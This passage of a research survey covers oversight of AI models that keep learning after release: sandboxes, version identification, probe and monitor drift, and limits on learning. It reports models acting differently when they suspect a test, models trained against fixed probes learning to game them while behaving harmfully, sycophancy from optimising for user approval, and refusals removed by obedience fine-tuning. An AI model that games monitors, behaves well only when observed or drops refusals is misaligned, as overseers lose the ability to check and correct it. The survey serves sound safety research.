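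Another objection is that developers already can't test every agent, because users combine models with tools and memory in new ways. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree, and argue that many of these agents are learning systems, so testing how they develop is part of the solution.

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, from the same series as Subramani and Arike's post, recommends work on sandboxes and forecasts but expresses uncertainty about whether the obstacles can be overcome. It also warns that tests of important capabilities can help developers improve them. If a sandbox shows how well a system learns, developers could easily use it to make the system learn faster.

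The main reason to use sandboxes instead of testing after every update is to save computation. In Chan's scenario of 720,000 updates a day, a suite of 1,000 prompts would require 720 million answers daily. Running the same suite once a week on 1,000 sandbox copies for 26 simulated weeks would take 26 million answers in total, plus the computation for the simulated work. But each new version of the model would need new runs, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 only ten weeks apart.

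A sandbox of that size would still miss rare failures. If none of 1,000 copies goes wrong, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. Among a million users, that could leave 3,000 with an unsafe assistant. The calculation also assumes that the simulated users behave like real ones.

### When a model adapts to the tests

A developer can easily keep a model from training on test prompts by pausing learning during the test or discarding the tested copy. But an outside evaluator who tests a live product has to rely on the developer to keep the prompts out of the training data.

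A model may also behave differently in a test than in use, even if it has never trained on that test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that an agent choosing its own tasks in a sandbox might explore more cautiously if it suspected a test. A monitor trained on records from such sandboxes would learn how the system develops under observation, and the monitor's forecasts could be wrong as soon as the system was released.

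Developers can adapt to tests as well. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) suggest measuring how much a model's answers to a large set of prompts have changed, and requiring disclosure or new tests when the change is too large. They admit that a provider could keep the model's answers to those prompts steady while its behaviour drifted elsewhere. Changing the prompts regularly, or giving private ones to trusted testers, would make this harder but not impossible.

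### Matching served models to tested ones

A test result is useful to outsiders only if they can tell which model it describes. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine developers that offer their models through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests. All nine use version names or dates, and seven publish numerical safety results. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the safety report.

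Published safety results can be hard to match to a specific version of a model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't identify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to identifying the tested version, since its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. But some of the results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten releases in nineteen months.

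One person assigned the scores from public documents, although a co-author checked the evidence. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, reaches the same conclusion from the public documents of seven developers and six hosting companies. It also describes small experiments in which behaviour varied with the language, the host and the date. Because the documents don't link the served system to a tested version, outsiders couldn't determine what caused these differences.

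Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined a code that OpenAI returns with its answers to identify the system configuration. They collected 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. None of the names, including those of dated snapshots, referred to a sufficiently stable configuration. Their definition of a configuration includes hardware and serving software, so some of the changes may have had little effect on behaviour.

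Other changes clearly matter. In April 2025, a training update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The company said it had put too much emphasis on short-term user approval, which a model that learned directly from its users might also optimise for. The name "GPT-4o" stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

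It is technically possible to identify model versions more precisely. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployed version with a content hash, a short code computed from its files. The code changes if the files do, so an evaluator can record it and later check that the version is identical. Contracts are another obstacle, since six of the nine developers have terms that ban benchmarking or could discourage it.

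Ristea and Mavroudis discuss two ways to check a hosted model. Attestation uses cryptography inside the provider's systems to prove which configuration is running. Behavioural fingerprinting sends the model a set of prompts and compares its answers with earlier ones, which requires no help from the provider. The result from Bakman and colleagues shows a weakness in fingerprinting models that will learn. The two networks in their two-weight example would have identical fingerprints before the update, even though one update step makes their outputs very different. Attestation that covered the weights would distinguish the two networks before the update.

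A model that updates its own weights will stop matching the hash of the tested version after the first update. The developer could publish the hash of the starting weights and keep a log of every later update and the data behind it. An investigator could then rebuild the version that a particular user had on a particular day, as long as the training software gives exactly the same result each time.

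## Whether internal probes and monitors keep their meaning

A log of updates can identify the weights used to answer a request, but overseers can't tell from it how the model will behave with those weights. They might learn more from the model's activations, for example by using a linear probe for truthfulness. The probe is useful only if its direction in the activations still represents what it did during calibration, and both long conversations and weight updates can change what it represents.

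### A factuality direction that reverses

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether probes keep their meaning when the model's weights are frozen. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They then trained a classifier to separate true answers from false ones using the model's activations at the answer, which gave them a "factuality" direction.

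The margin score is the classifier's score for the true answer to each question minus its score for the false one, summed over all questions. If the true answer scores 4 and the false one −3, the question contributes 7. If a conversation changes these scores to −2 and 1, the question contributes −3, because the classifier now rates the false answer as more factual.

In a warm-up experiment, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included two wrong answers. The margin on other questions became negative. The classifier may have learned to detect whichever answer the situation called for, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the model had stopped representing the facts. To address this, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the classifier's training data, with the true answers still labelled as true, and used the resulting stricter direction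 from then on.

They next replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The model's answers changed similarly, as this table of its accuracy shows.

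| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The direction also reversed when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two models, the direction switched back and forth as Gemma read each side's lines. Fiction had much less effect. The margin hardly moved after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a language model becoming conscious. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations follow the role the model is playing, which would also explain why Gemini copied reckless advice from its own earlier answers but not from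 documents.

The consciousness questions are a weak test because people disagree about the right answers. The chakra questions are a clearer test, but the study covers only a few conversations. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and nearly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

Suppose a developer calibrates a truthfulness probe on short prompts and uses it to stop a model from stating falsehoods. After the chakra conversation, the probe would tend to pass false claims about chakras and flag true ones. Spot checks with general science questions would not reveal the problem. To find it, the developer would have to test the probe on the subject of the conversation, using claims already known to be true or false.

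Much shorter prompts can also make probes unreliable. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that, on simple factual tasks, adding instructions to the prompt made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that existing truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B missed sycophantic lies, but a probe trained on every type of lie in the study did well on all of them. More varied calibration data should therefore help.

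Steering a model by adding a direction to its activations can fail in a similar way. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that pushed Gemma towards answering "yes" with no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, adding the same direction made "no" more likely. Steering still worked as intended after the consciousness conversation, so a developer who tested only that conversation would have missed the problem.

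### Long inputs

Some probes fail on long inputs for the simpler reason that they average their scores over all tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A basic averaging probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks placed in very long prompts.

Averaging dilutes the signal from a short harmful request in a long prompt. If each token of a 50-token harmful request scores 10 and the rest of the prompt is ordinary code scoring −1 per token, the average is 4.5 in a 100-token prompt but almost exactly −1 in a 900,000-token prompt.

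Kramár and colleagues largely fixed the problem with long prompts by using the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, giving more weight to important tokens. Their chosen probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts, although it had trained only on short ones. Using a maximum does create more chances for a false alarm as the text grows, and one design flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also worked well, but cost 22 times as much. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. None of these fixes would help if the direction a probe relies on had reversed.

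*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) identifies a related problem with sparse autoencoders. Standard training treats the features at each token as independent of those at earlier tokens, and assumes that roughly the same number of features is enough throughout a text. In the two models studied, however, activations became more complex as the text went on, and the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of their variation.

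Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into a part that earlier text predicts and a part that is new. The predictable part changes slowly, so it may be a good place to look for drift in a long session. But the analyser is trained on activations from one set of weights, so it would need rechecking if those weights changed.

### Probes after a weight update

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then updated the models in up to twelve ways without changing the probes. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

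Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with adapters lowered it that much in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the underlying model was also quantized. About one fine-tuned case in seven ended with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan considers unusable. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

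The updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed, since probes retrained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a way to repair the original probes without labels, by running the old and new models on the same texts and learning a map from the new activations to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. The standard was lenient, since a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUC, but average scores for the two most fragile types of probe returned to about their original level.

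In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reports faster decay, with probes falling to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A map fitted without labels again restored them. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of examples. After refusal training on a 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 points of AUC on a 100-point scale, while probes using this method lost less than 5 on average.

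Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to learning from documents. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, they trained models on invented reports and news articles describing how an AI model behaves. Qwen3-14B then became less accurate about unrelated things. For example, the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. The AUC of probes fitted before this training to tell real things from fictional ones fell from 0.84 to 0.65.

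That drop could mean that the probes no longer worked properly on the changed model, or that the model no longer distinguished fact from fiction as clearly. Training a new probe would help show which. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82, although that model also became much worse at separating real things from invented ones in its answers. A steady probe score is therefore weak evidence that behaviour has stayed the same.

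None of these studies tests a probe on a model that trains on its input during use. Recalibrating a probe for TTT-E2E would be difficult, since running 1,000 calibration prompts after each of its 128 updates would take 128,000 runs for one 128K-token document. But the updates change only the last quarter of the blocks. A probe on an earlier block would receive activations from unchanged weights, so it wouldn't need recalibrating after an update, but it also couldn't detect what the model had learned from it.

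### Alarm thresholds

AUC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, but a monitor also needs a threshold for raising the alarm. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the probes to updated versions of public models. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC changed by at most 0.0058 across their 18 main comparisons.

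If a probe's scores on harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of those prompts lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average score. An update that raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the ranking of prompts unchanged but puts about 15% of harmless prompts above the threshold. Lowering every score by the same amount would almost eliminate false alarms, but the probe would also miss more harmful requests.

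False alarms at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. In the other nine, they doubled in two and halved in one. The two groups differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so it isn't clear from these results which updates are riskier. A developer can correct the false alarm rate by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. This brought false alarms back to about 1% in all nine comparisons in the first group.

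Using a probe's score for training as well as monitoring creates a different problem. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models trained against a fixed probe learned to get good scores while behaving harmfully. A new probe could still detect the property the fixed probe was meant to detect, and updating the probe throughout training reduced the harmful behaviour. Developers of a product that learns from its users would have to keep the monitors' scores out of the reward or keep retraining the monitors.

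### Sparse autoencoders and steering vectors

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) analysed a fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B using sparse autoencoders trained on the original model. After fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of a logical reasoning task, activations at a late layer pointed in almost the same direction as before, with an average cosine similarity of 0.960 (1 means identical directions), but the similarity of the autoencoder's features had fallen to 0.557. Part of the reason may be that a feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, so a small change in that input can switch it on or off.

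This doesn't show that the features' labels had become wrong, because a feature labelled "legal disclaimers" might still respond to legal disclaimers in a model that now writes fewer of them. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found that autoencoders trained on a base model reconstructed the chat version's activations almost as well as ones trained on the chat model itself. It suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features.

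An autoencoder can perform well on average but have a larger error in the direction that matters most to a safety team. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a base-model autoencoder and one adapted to chat performed similarly overall on a Gemma chat model. But the base-model version reproduced the refusal direction with a similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.98 for the chat-adapted version.

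There is less evidence on steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the best direction for detecting truthfulness or sentiment differed from the best one for changing it in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. When they transferred directions between models, probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, while steering usually lost more of its effect. Confirming that a probe still works is therefore not enough to show that steering does too.

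The effectiveness of steering can also change as a model trains. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, steered a 1.4-billion-parameter model towards the correct answer when it had made a mistake. This fixed 9 of 324 mistakes at training step 1,000 and 239 of 298 at step 8,000. But they found a new steering vector at each stage, and neither study tested how long an old one keeps working as a model continues to learn.

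### Tracking traits through training

An overseer could measure how a model's traits change during training instead of waiting for a probe to fail. *Emergent Misalignment* (Park, Chauhan and Liu, 2026), a workshop presentation at the machine learning conference ICLR, describes doing this every two steps while fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical or mathematical answers. A judge model scored the outputs for hallucination (making things up) and "evil" (intending to harm or manipulate).

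With medical data, hallucination began rising at step 2 and evil at steps 14–16. Park and colleagues suggest using hallucination as an early warning of evil and put its lead at 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps, but the starting points they report are only 12 to 14 steps apart. With mathematical data, hallucination rose sharply while evil stayed near zero, so the warning would have been a false alarm.

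In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations to track seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. Before fine-tuning, they found a direction for each trait by comparing activations under opposing instructions. Every ten steps during fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. A program trained on earlier runs used these seven measurements to predict how often the model would give misaligned answers.

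Across 468 checkpoints from new datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it raised an alarm before or as the behaviour crossed the danger threshold. Fixed probes often become unreliable, but fixed directions can work here because the monitor uses movement as its signal and has learned from other runs to recognise dangerous movement.

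Its dependence on those earlier runs is also its main weakness. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated a separate monitor for each model and found that longer training or a different update method might require recalibration. Most of their dangerous datasets consisted of plausible-sounding harmful advice. A product that learns from months of mostly ordinary work could change in ways that no calibration run covered.

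### Checking whether a safety mechanism survives

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that overseers will eventually be able to directly check the mechanism behind a behaviour. If researchers knew, for example, which 50 features produce refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates instead of testing an endless range of prompts. They might notice a mechanism weakening while the model still passed most behavioural tests. The initiative calls this "differential interpretability" and says that mature methods for it don't yet exist.

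Researchers have some tools for comparing models. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes "model diffing", which uses sparse autoencoders to track how features change between stages of training. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) studies continual learning with crosscoders, a related tool that can learn one set of features for several versions of a model.

To certify refusals, researchers would first need a reasonably complete account of how a model refuses. A model may refuse through several mechanisms, and a check that covered only one would miss damage to the others. Researchers would also have to recognise the same feature after an update, which is difficult when activations move as much as they did in Duan's and Chopra's experiments. Finally, they would need to know how much change is dangerous, since Nghiem and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can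 also change a model a lot.

Even an intact mechanism may not do its job. Shire and Kim cite a study of compressed models in which a probe still recognised harmful requests, but this did not guarantee that the model would refuse them. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) describes a security model that, after fine-tuning, kept its parent model's mechanism for classifying scripts but still failed on some inputs. A useful check would have to follow the model from recognising a harmful request to refusing it, using requests like those the system now receives.

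### Lessons that leave no text

A coding assistant that follows a lesson in its notes file may mention the note in its written reasoning. Once gradient steps have moved the lesson into the weights, as in Saka's most successful updates, the assistant can act on it with no note in its context to mention. The same problem arises when the lesson is stored in a fast matrix or a memory bank that people can't read.

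Storing lessons in a model's weights instead of in written notes could weaken monitors that read the model's reasoning. Suppose a model has learned that users who complain about refusals are usually honest. If that lesson is in a note, a monitor can see it and perhaps also the model's reference to it. If it is in the weights, the monitor may see only a routine decision to help. The model might still explain its habit, but none of the studies above measures how often it would.

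One possible replacement is a tool that translates activations into words. In the kind Dingeto examined, one model describes an activation and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. A close reconstruction is supposed to show that the description is faithful. Dingeto changed individual claims in descriptions of a Qwen model's activations and found that only about 2% of the specific claims affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher because the test is not very sensitive. Still, the descriptions mostly captured the general subject. A reviewer might learn that the assistant was dealing with database security without learning which rule it was following. Such a tool also describes activations rather than weights, so a lesson the model has learned can appear only when an input makes the model use it.

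Dingeto's solution is to train small extra predictors alongside the model, which push it to keep chosen information in a form that simple probes can detect. In a 160-million-parameter model, new probes detected the presence of 64 chosen words with an AUC of at least 0.95, compared with about 0.8 without this training. But the developer has to choose the information beforehand, which is hard when it is something the model will learn from its users.

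## Whether limits on learning can keep behaviour within tested bounds

Overseers often can't tell what a model has learned, so developers may prefer to limit what it can learn. Most experiments on such limits use ordinary fine-tuning of small open models. That fine-tuning has a clear beginning and end, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about a product that keeps learning during use.

### Resetting the weights

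A reset restores the tested weights after each answer or session, so nothing from one session can carry over to the next through the weights. A developer can verify the reset exactly by checking that the restored file has the same hash as the file that evaluators tested.

Resetting the weights limits how long a change lasts but not how large it gets. Antonelli and colleagues restored the original weights before every request, and their models still gave more harmful answers after training on the request itself. A developer who relies on resets therefore has to test the model after a typical session's updates. The system must also clear fast matrices and saved notes, or the session's effects will remain in them.

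### Early updates and frozen layers

A model can still hold facts that it seems to have forgotten. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a language model on facts about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 gradient steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. But when they briefly retrained it on half of the old questions, its accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%. The early steps had disrupted how the model answered, but the facts remained in its weights. Mixing 20% of the old data into the new training kept final accuracy on the first group at 77%, compared with 11% without it.

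Refusals behaved similarly in a small test. Training Llama 2 7B on ten examples that cast it as an absolutely obedient agent cut its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals of harmful requests then raised the score to about 99%, which suggests that the model had kept most of what it needed to refuse. But the score covers only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also do well. Another ten examples could probably remove the restored behaviour.

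The early steps caused most of the damage in the bottom layers, those nearest the input, so Zheng and colleagues tried freezing those layers. Without freezing, training on the ten obedience examples made the model comply with 99.8% of harmful requests. Freezing three layers lowered this to 79.6%, and freezing six lowered it to 1.15%. Zheng and colleagues say they are not proposing a defence against attacks.

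TTT-E2E and Saka's method already leave the lower three-quarters of a model's blocks unchanged, which may help protect refusals, but other behaviours depend on other layers. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes swapping layers between two versions of a 64-layer coding model. The two versions' weights differed by similar amounts in almost every layer, but the middle half of the layers accounted for the whole difference in behaviour. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found weak evidence that the most damaging updates partly reverse safety training in the final layer, which TTT-E2E does update. A developer would have to test which layers matter for each behaviour.

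### Replaying safety examples

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They first trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. Then they fine-tuned an adapter on 5,000 school mathematics problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, or 10,000 programming tasks. In a second round, harmful requests with harmful answers made up a tenth of the data.

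One study compared several methods from research on continual learning. Dark experience replay (DER) stores a few hundred safety prompts along with the raw scores that the safe model gave to possible next tokens, and penalises the new model for departing from those scores. A-GEM uses stored safety examples to detect and remove harmful parts of an update. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights, especially those most important for safety. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's last internal state on the user's own data, so it needs no safety examples. Lisa, an existing safety method, alternates between training on user data and training on safety data.

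The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, averaged over three test sets.

| Method | Maths, harmless data | Reviews, harmless data | Code, harmless data | Maths, 10% harmful | Reviews, 10% harmful | Code, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
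| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | – | – | – |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Lisa | 0 | – | – | 1.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |

Alssum and colleagues rank DER best overall, although with 10% harmful data at least one of Lisa and LwF beat it on each task. DER's advantage is that it did well everywhere. When harmful examples made up 30% of the mathematics data, the rate was 4.8% with DER, 7.1% with Lisa and 59.9% with LwF. DER also reduced mathematics accuracy only slightly, to 20.8% with 10% harmful data, compared with 22.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. LwF's rates are identical in the two halves of the table, which may be a copying error.

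Replay can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. After the mathematics training with 10% harmful data, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Some of its apparent safety may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse. But replay needs little data. Cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised the rate of harmful answers only from 2.3% to 3.5%. A developer could easily store 50 examples for each of many behaviours, but couldn't rely on replay to protect a behaviour that nobody thought to include.

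### Screening what the model learns from

Training a model on 5,000 school mathematics problems left it answering two-thirds of harmful requests, though a filter for dangerous content would have passed every problem. Filtering therefore can't be the only safeguard, but it is still worthwhile against deliberate poisoning, since *Adaptation or Poisoning?* found that most of the harm from updates disappeared when models learned from unrelated or benign text.

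Bach and colleagues screen examples by the size of the gradient they produce instead of by their content. They fine-tuned models on a fifth of Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions, and chose that fifth in different ways. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful answers to 2.1% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients raised this to 18.4%, compared with 12.7% for a random selection and 5.8% for examples with gradients near the median. The large-gradient examples tended to be ones where the expected answer was a word or two and the model would have written much more, so a person checking the data for dangerous content would have had no reason to remove them.

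This filter needs no safety examples, but it discards the text that the model predicts worst, which may include what a user most wants it to learn. Models trained on the examples with the smallest gradients were safer still, but they scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on their tasks. Titans does the opposite of this filter and stores surprising tokens most strongly.

### Distance in weights and distance in behaviour

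A developer can also limit how far the weights move, for example with the pull towards the original weights that Krause and colleagues used in dynamic evaluation. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, add the same kind of pull when they retrain a reasoning model to be safer. Their starting model is unsafe, so although staying close to it helps preserve its mathematical ability, making it safer requires moving away from it. Staying close to the original weights therefore helps keep a model safe only to the extent that the original model was safe.

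A model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with the option to reason before answering switched off and on. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, unsafe answers rose from 31.7% to 40.8% when reasoning was switched on.

When the weights do move, the direction matters as much as the distance. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, show that for a small change Δθ, the loss of a safety behaviour is approximately

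½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The Fisher information matrix, F, measures how sharply the model's answers to safety prompts respond to each direction of change. Moving a distance s along a direction with sensitivity c does damage of ½cs². If c is 100, a move of 0.1 does damage of 0.5. If c is 0.01, a move of 1 does damage of 0.005, so a step ten times as long does a hundredth of the damage. Two networks whose answers all match can also react very differently to the same gradient step, as in Bakman and colleagues' two-weight example.

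Research on "safety basins" may give only limited support for a simple cap on how far a model's weights can move. *AsFT* (2025) defines a safety basin as a region around a model's weights where it stays safe under limited changes in random directions. But gradient steps are not random, and a much smaller change in a sensitive direction could take the model out of the basin. Bach and colleagues describe the basin's edges as sharp, so a model might show little decline before it fails.

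Measuring the change in the model's answers is better. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's probabilities P and the updated model's probabilities Q:

KL = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

The sum runs over possible answers y, and the result is zero only if the two models give every answer the same probability. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested how well different measures predict forgetting in a small image-recognition network. KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%. In language models, KL explained 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker relationship, with a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting.

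These two studies measured the loss of general skills, but an overseer cares more about particular behaviours. Springer and colleagues prove that if the original model behaves ideally, the loss of a safety behaviour equals the KL divergence on the prompts where that behaviour matters. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and an update cuts the chance of refusing it from 99% to 1% while changing nothing else. If "refuse" and "comply" are the only possible answers, the KL divergence is 4.5 on the harmful requests but 0.00045 averaged over all requests, so a developer who monitored only ordinary traffic would see almost no change.

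A KL limit on a given prompt guarantees that the probability of any kind of answer can change by at most √(KL/2). This follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. A KL of 0.02, for example, allows a change of up to 10 percentage points. However, KL adds up across the tokens of an answer, so an average of 0.001 per token comes to 0.5 over 500 tokens, which allows a change of up to 50 points. The guarantee also covers only the prompts that the developer measured. A limit tight enough to be reassuring is feasible on safety prompts, but the same limit on every prompt would prevent most learning.

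Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forgot less when trained with reinforcement learning than when trained on supplied answers, because reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives. Products that learn from their own successes might therefore stay closer to their tested behaviour. But a model could still learn to comply with requests it used to refuse if the reward favoured compliance.

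### Removing the conflicting part of an update

Suppose a gradient from user data is g and a gradient from safety examples is a. If their dot product is negative, a step that helps with one works against the other. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, then replace g with

g′ = g − (g · a / ‖a‖²) a

For g = (1, −0.5) and a = (0, 1), the result is (1, 0), which keeps the useful part and removes the conflicting part. The method also trains the model to match the original model's probabilities on safety prompts. When 5% to 25% of the data was harmful, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of harmful requests on average, compared with 49.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

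The weak point is harmless data, which most users supply. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.02 between the two gradients on such data, so on average there was no conflict to remove, yet harmless data can still weaken refusals. Springer and colleagues offer an explanation by proving that, under certain conditions, training can start out perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety and then curve into them. In early training, the minimum damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies it by 16. That pattern would favour short sessions with resets, but it doesn't fit the results for Antonelli and colleagues' three smaller Qwen models, where the harm was usually greatest after a single step.

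Removing conflicts at every step also takes two to three times as much computation as ordinary training, according to *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026).

### Many updates in a row

A safeguard that weakens slightly with each update may look fine after one and fail after ten. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama 2 7B on harmless data from medicine, law, code, finance and science in turn. They measured safety by averaging scores for refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

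| Method | Start | After 1 subject | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 43.6 | 24.9 |
| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 64.8 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 67.4 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor estimates which directions in the adapter matter most for safety and removes most of each update's component along them. It repeats the estimate after each subject. Without this step, the score after three subjects was 80.1 instead of 85.2. SafeAnchor also tests the model on 200 harmful questions after each subject. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below the original model's, it briefly retrains the model on safety examples.

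The comparison with the original model is important because if each version only had to come within 5% of the previous one, refusals could decline indefinitely without an alarm. Even with this comparison, SafeAnchor's overall score fell by almost 11% over five subjects. If it kept falling by about two points per subject, it would halve after 23 subjects, but nobody has tested a sequence that long. The check also measures only refusals, so truthfulness or bias could worsen without triggering it.

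Guo and colleagues didn't test DER. In their study, mixing in safety examples did much worse than replay did in *Unforgotten Safety*, perhaps because their model went through several subjects or because DER matches stored probabilities. Testing DER over 20 or 30 updates would be more useful than another comparison after a single update.

### Repeating character training

Repeating safety training, say every week, would again make it the most recent influence on the model's weights. The sessions could use conversations that show refusals as well as the honesty and care the model should have.

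The evidence for this is indirect. Ten refusal examples were enough to restore Llama 2's safety score. Latif and colleagues used 30 training prompts to make a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model safer while largely preserving its mathematical ability, but the same judge model scored answers in training and testing, so some of the gain may reflect what that judge scores highly. Neither experiment restored a model's whole character or repeated the treatment after letting the model resume learning.

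If a model is retrained every Monday to restore good behaviour, it could still behave badly from Tuesday until the next session. The retraining could also overwrite some of what users wanted the model to learn, and it might restore good behaviour only on prompts like those in the training set.

### Logging updates and rolling back

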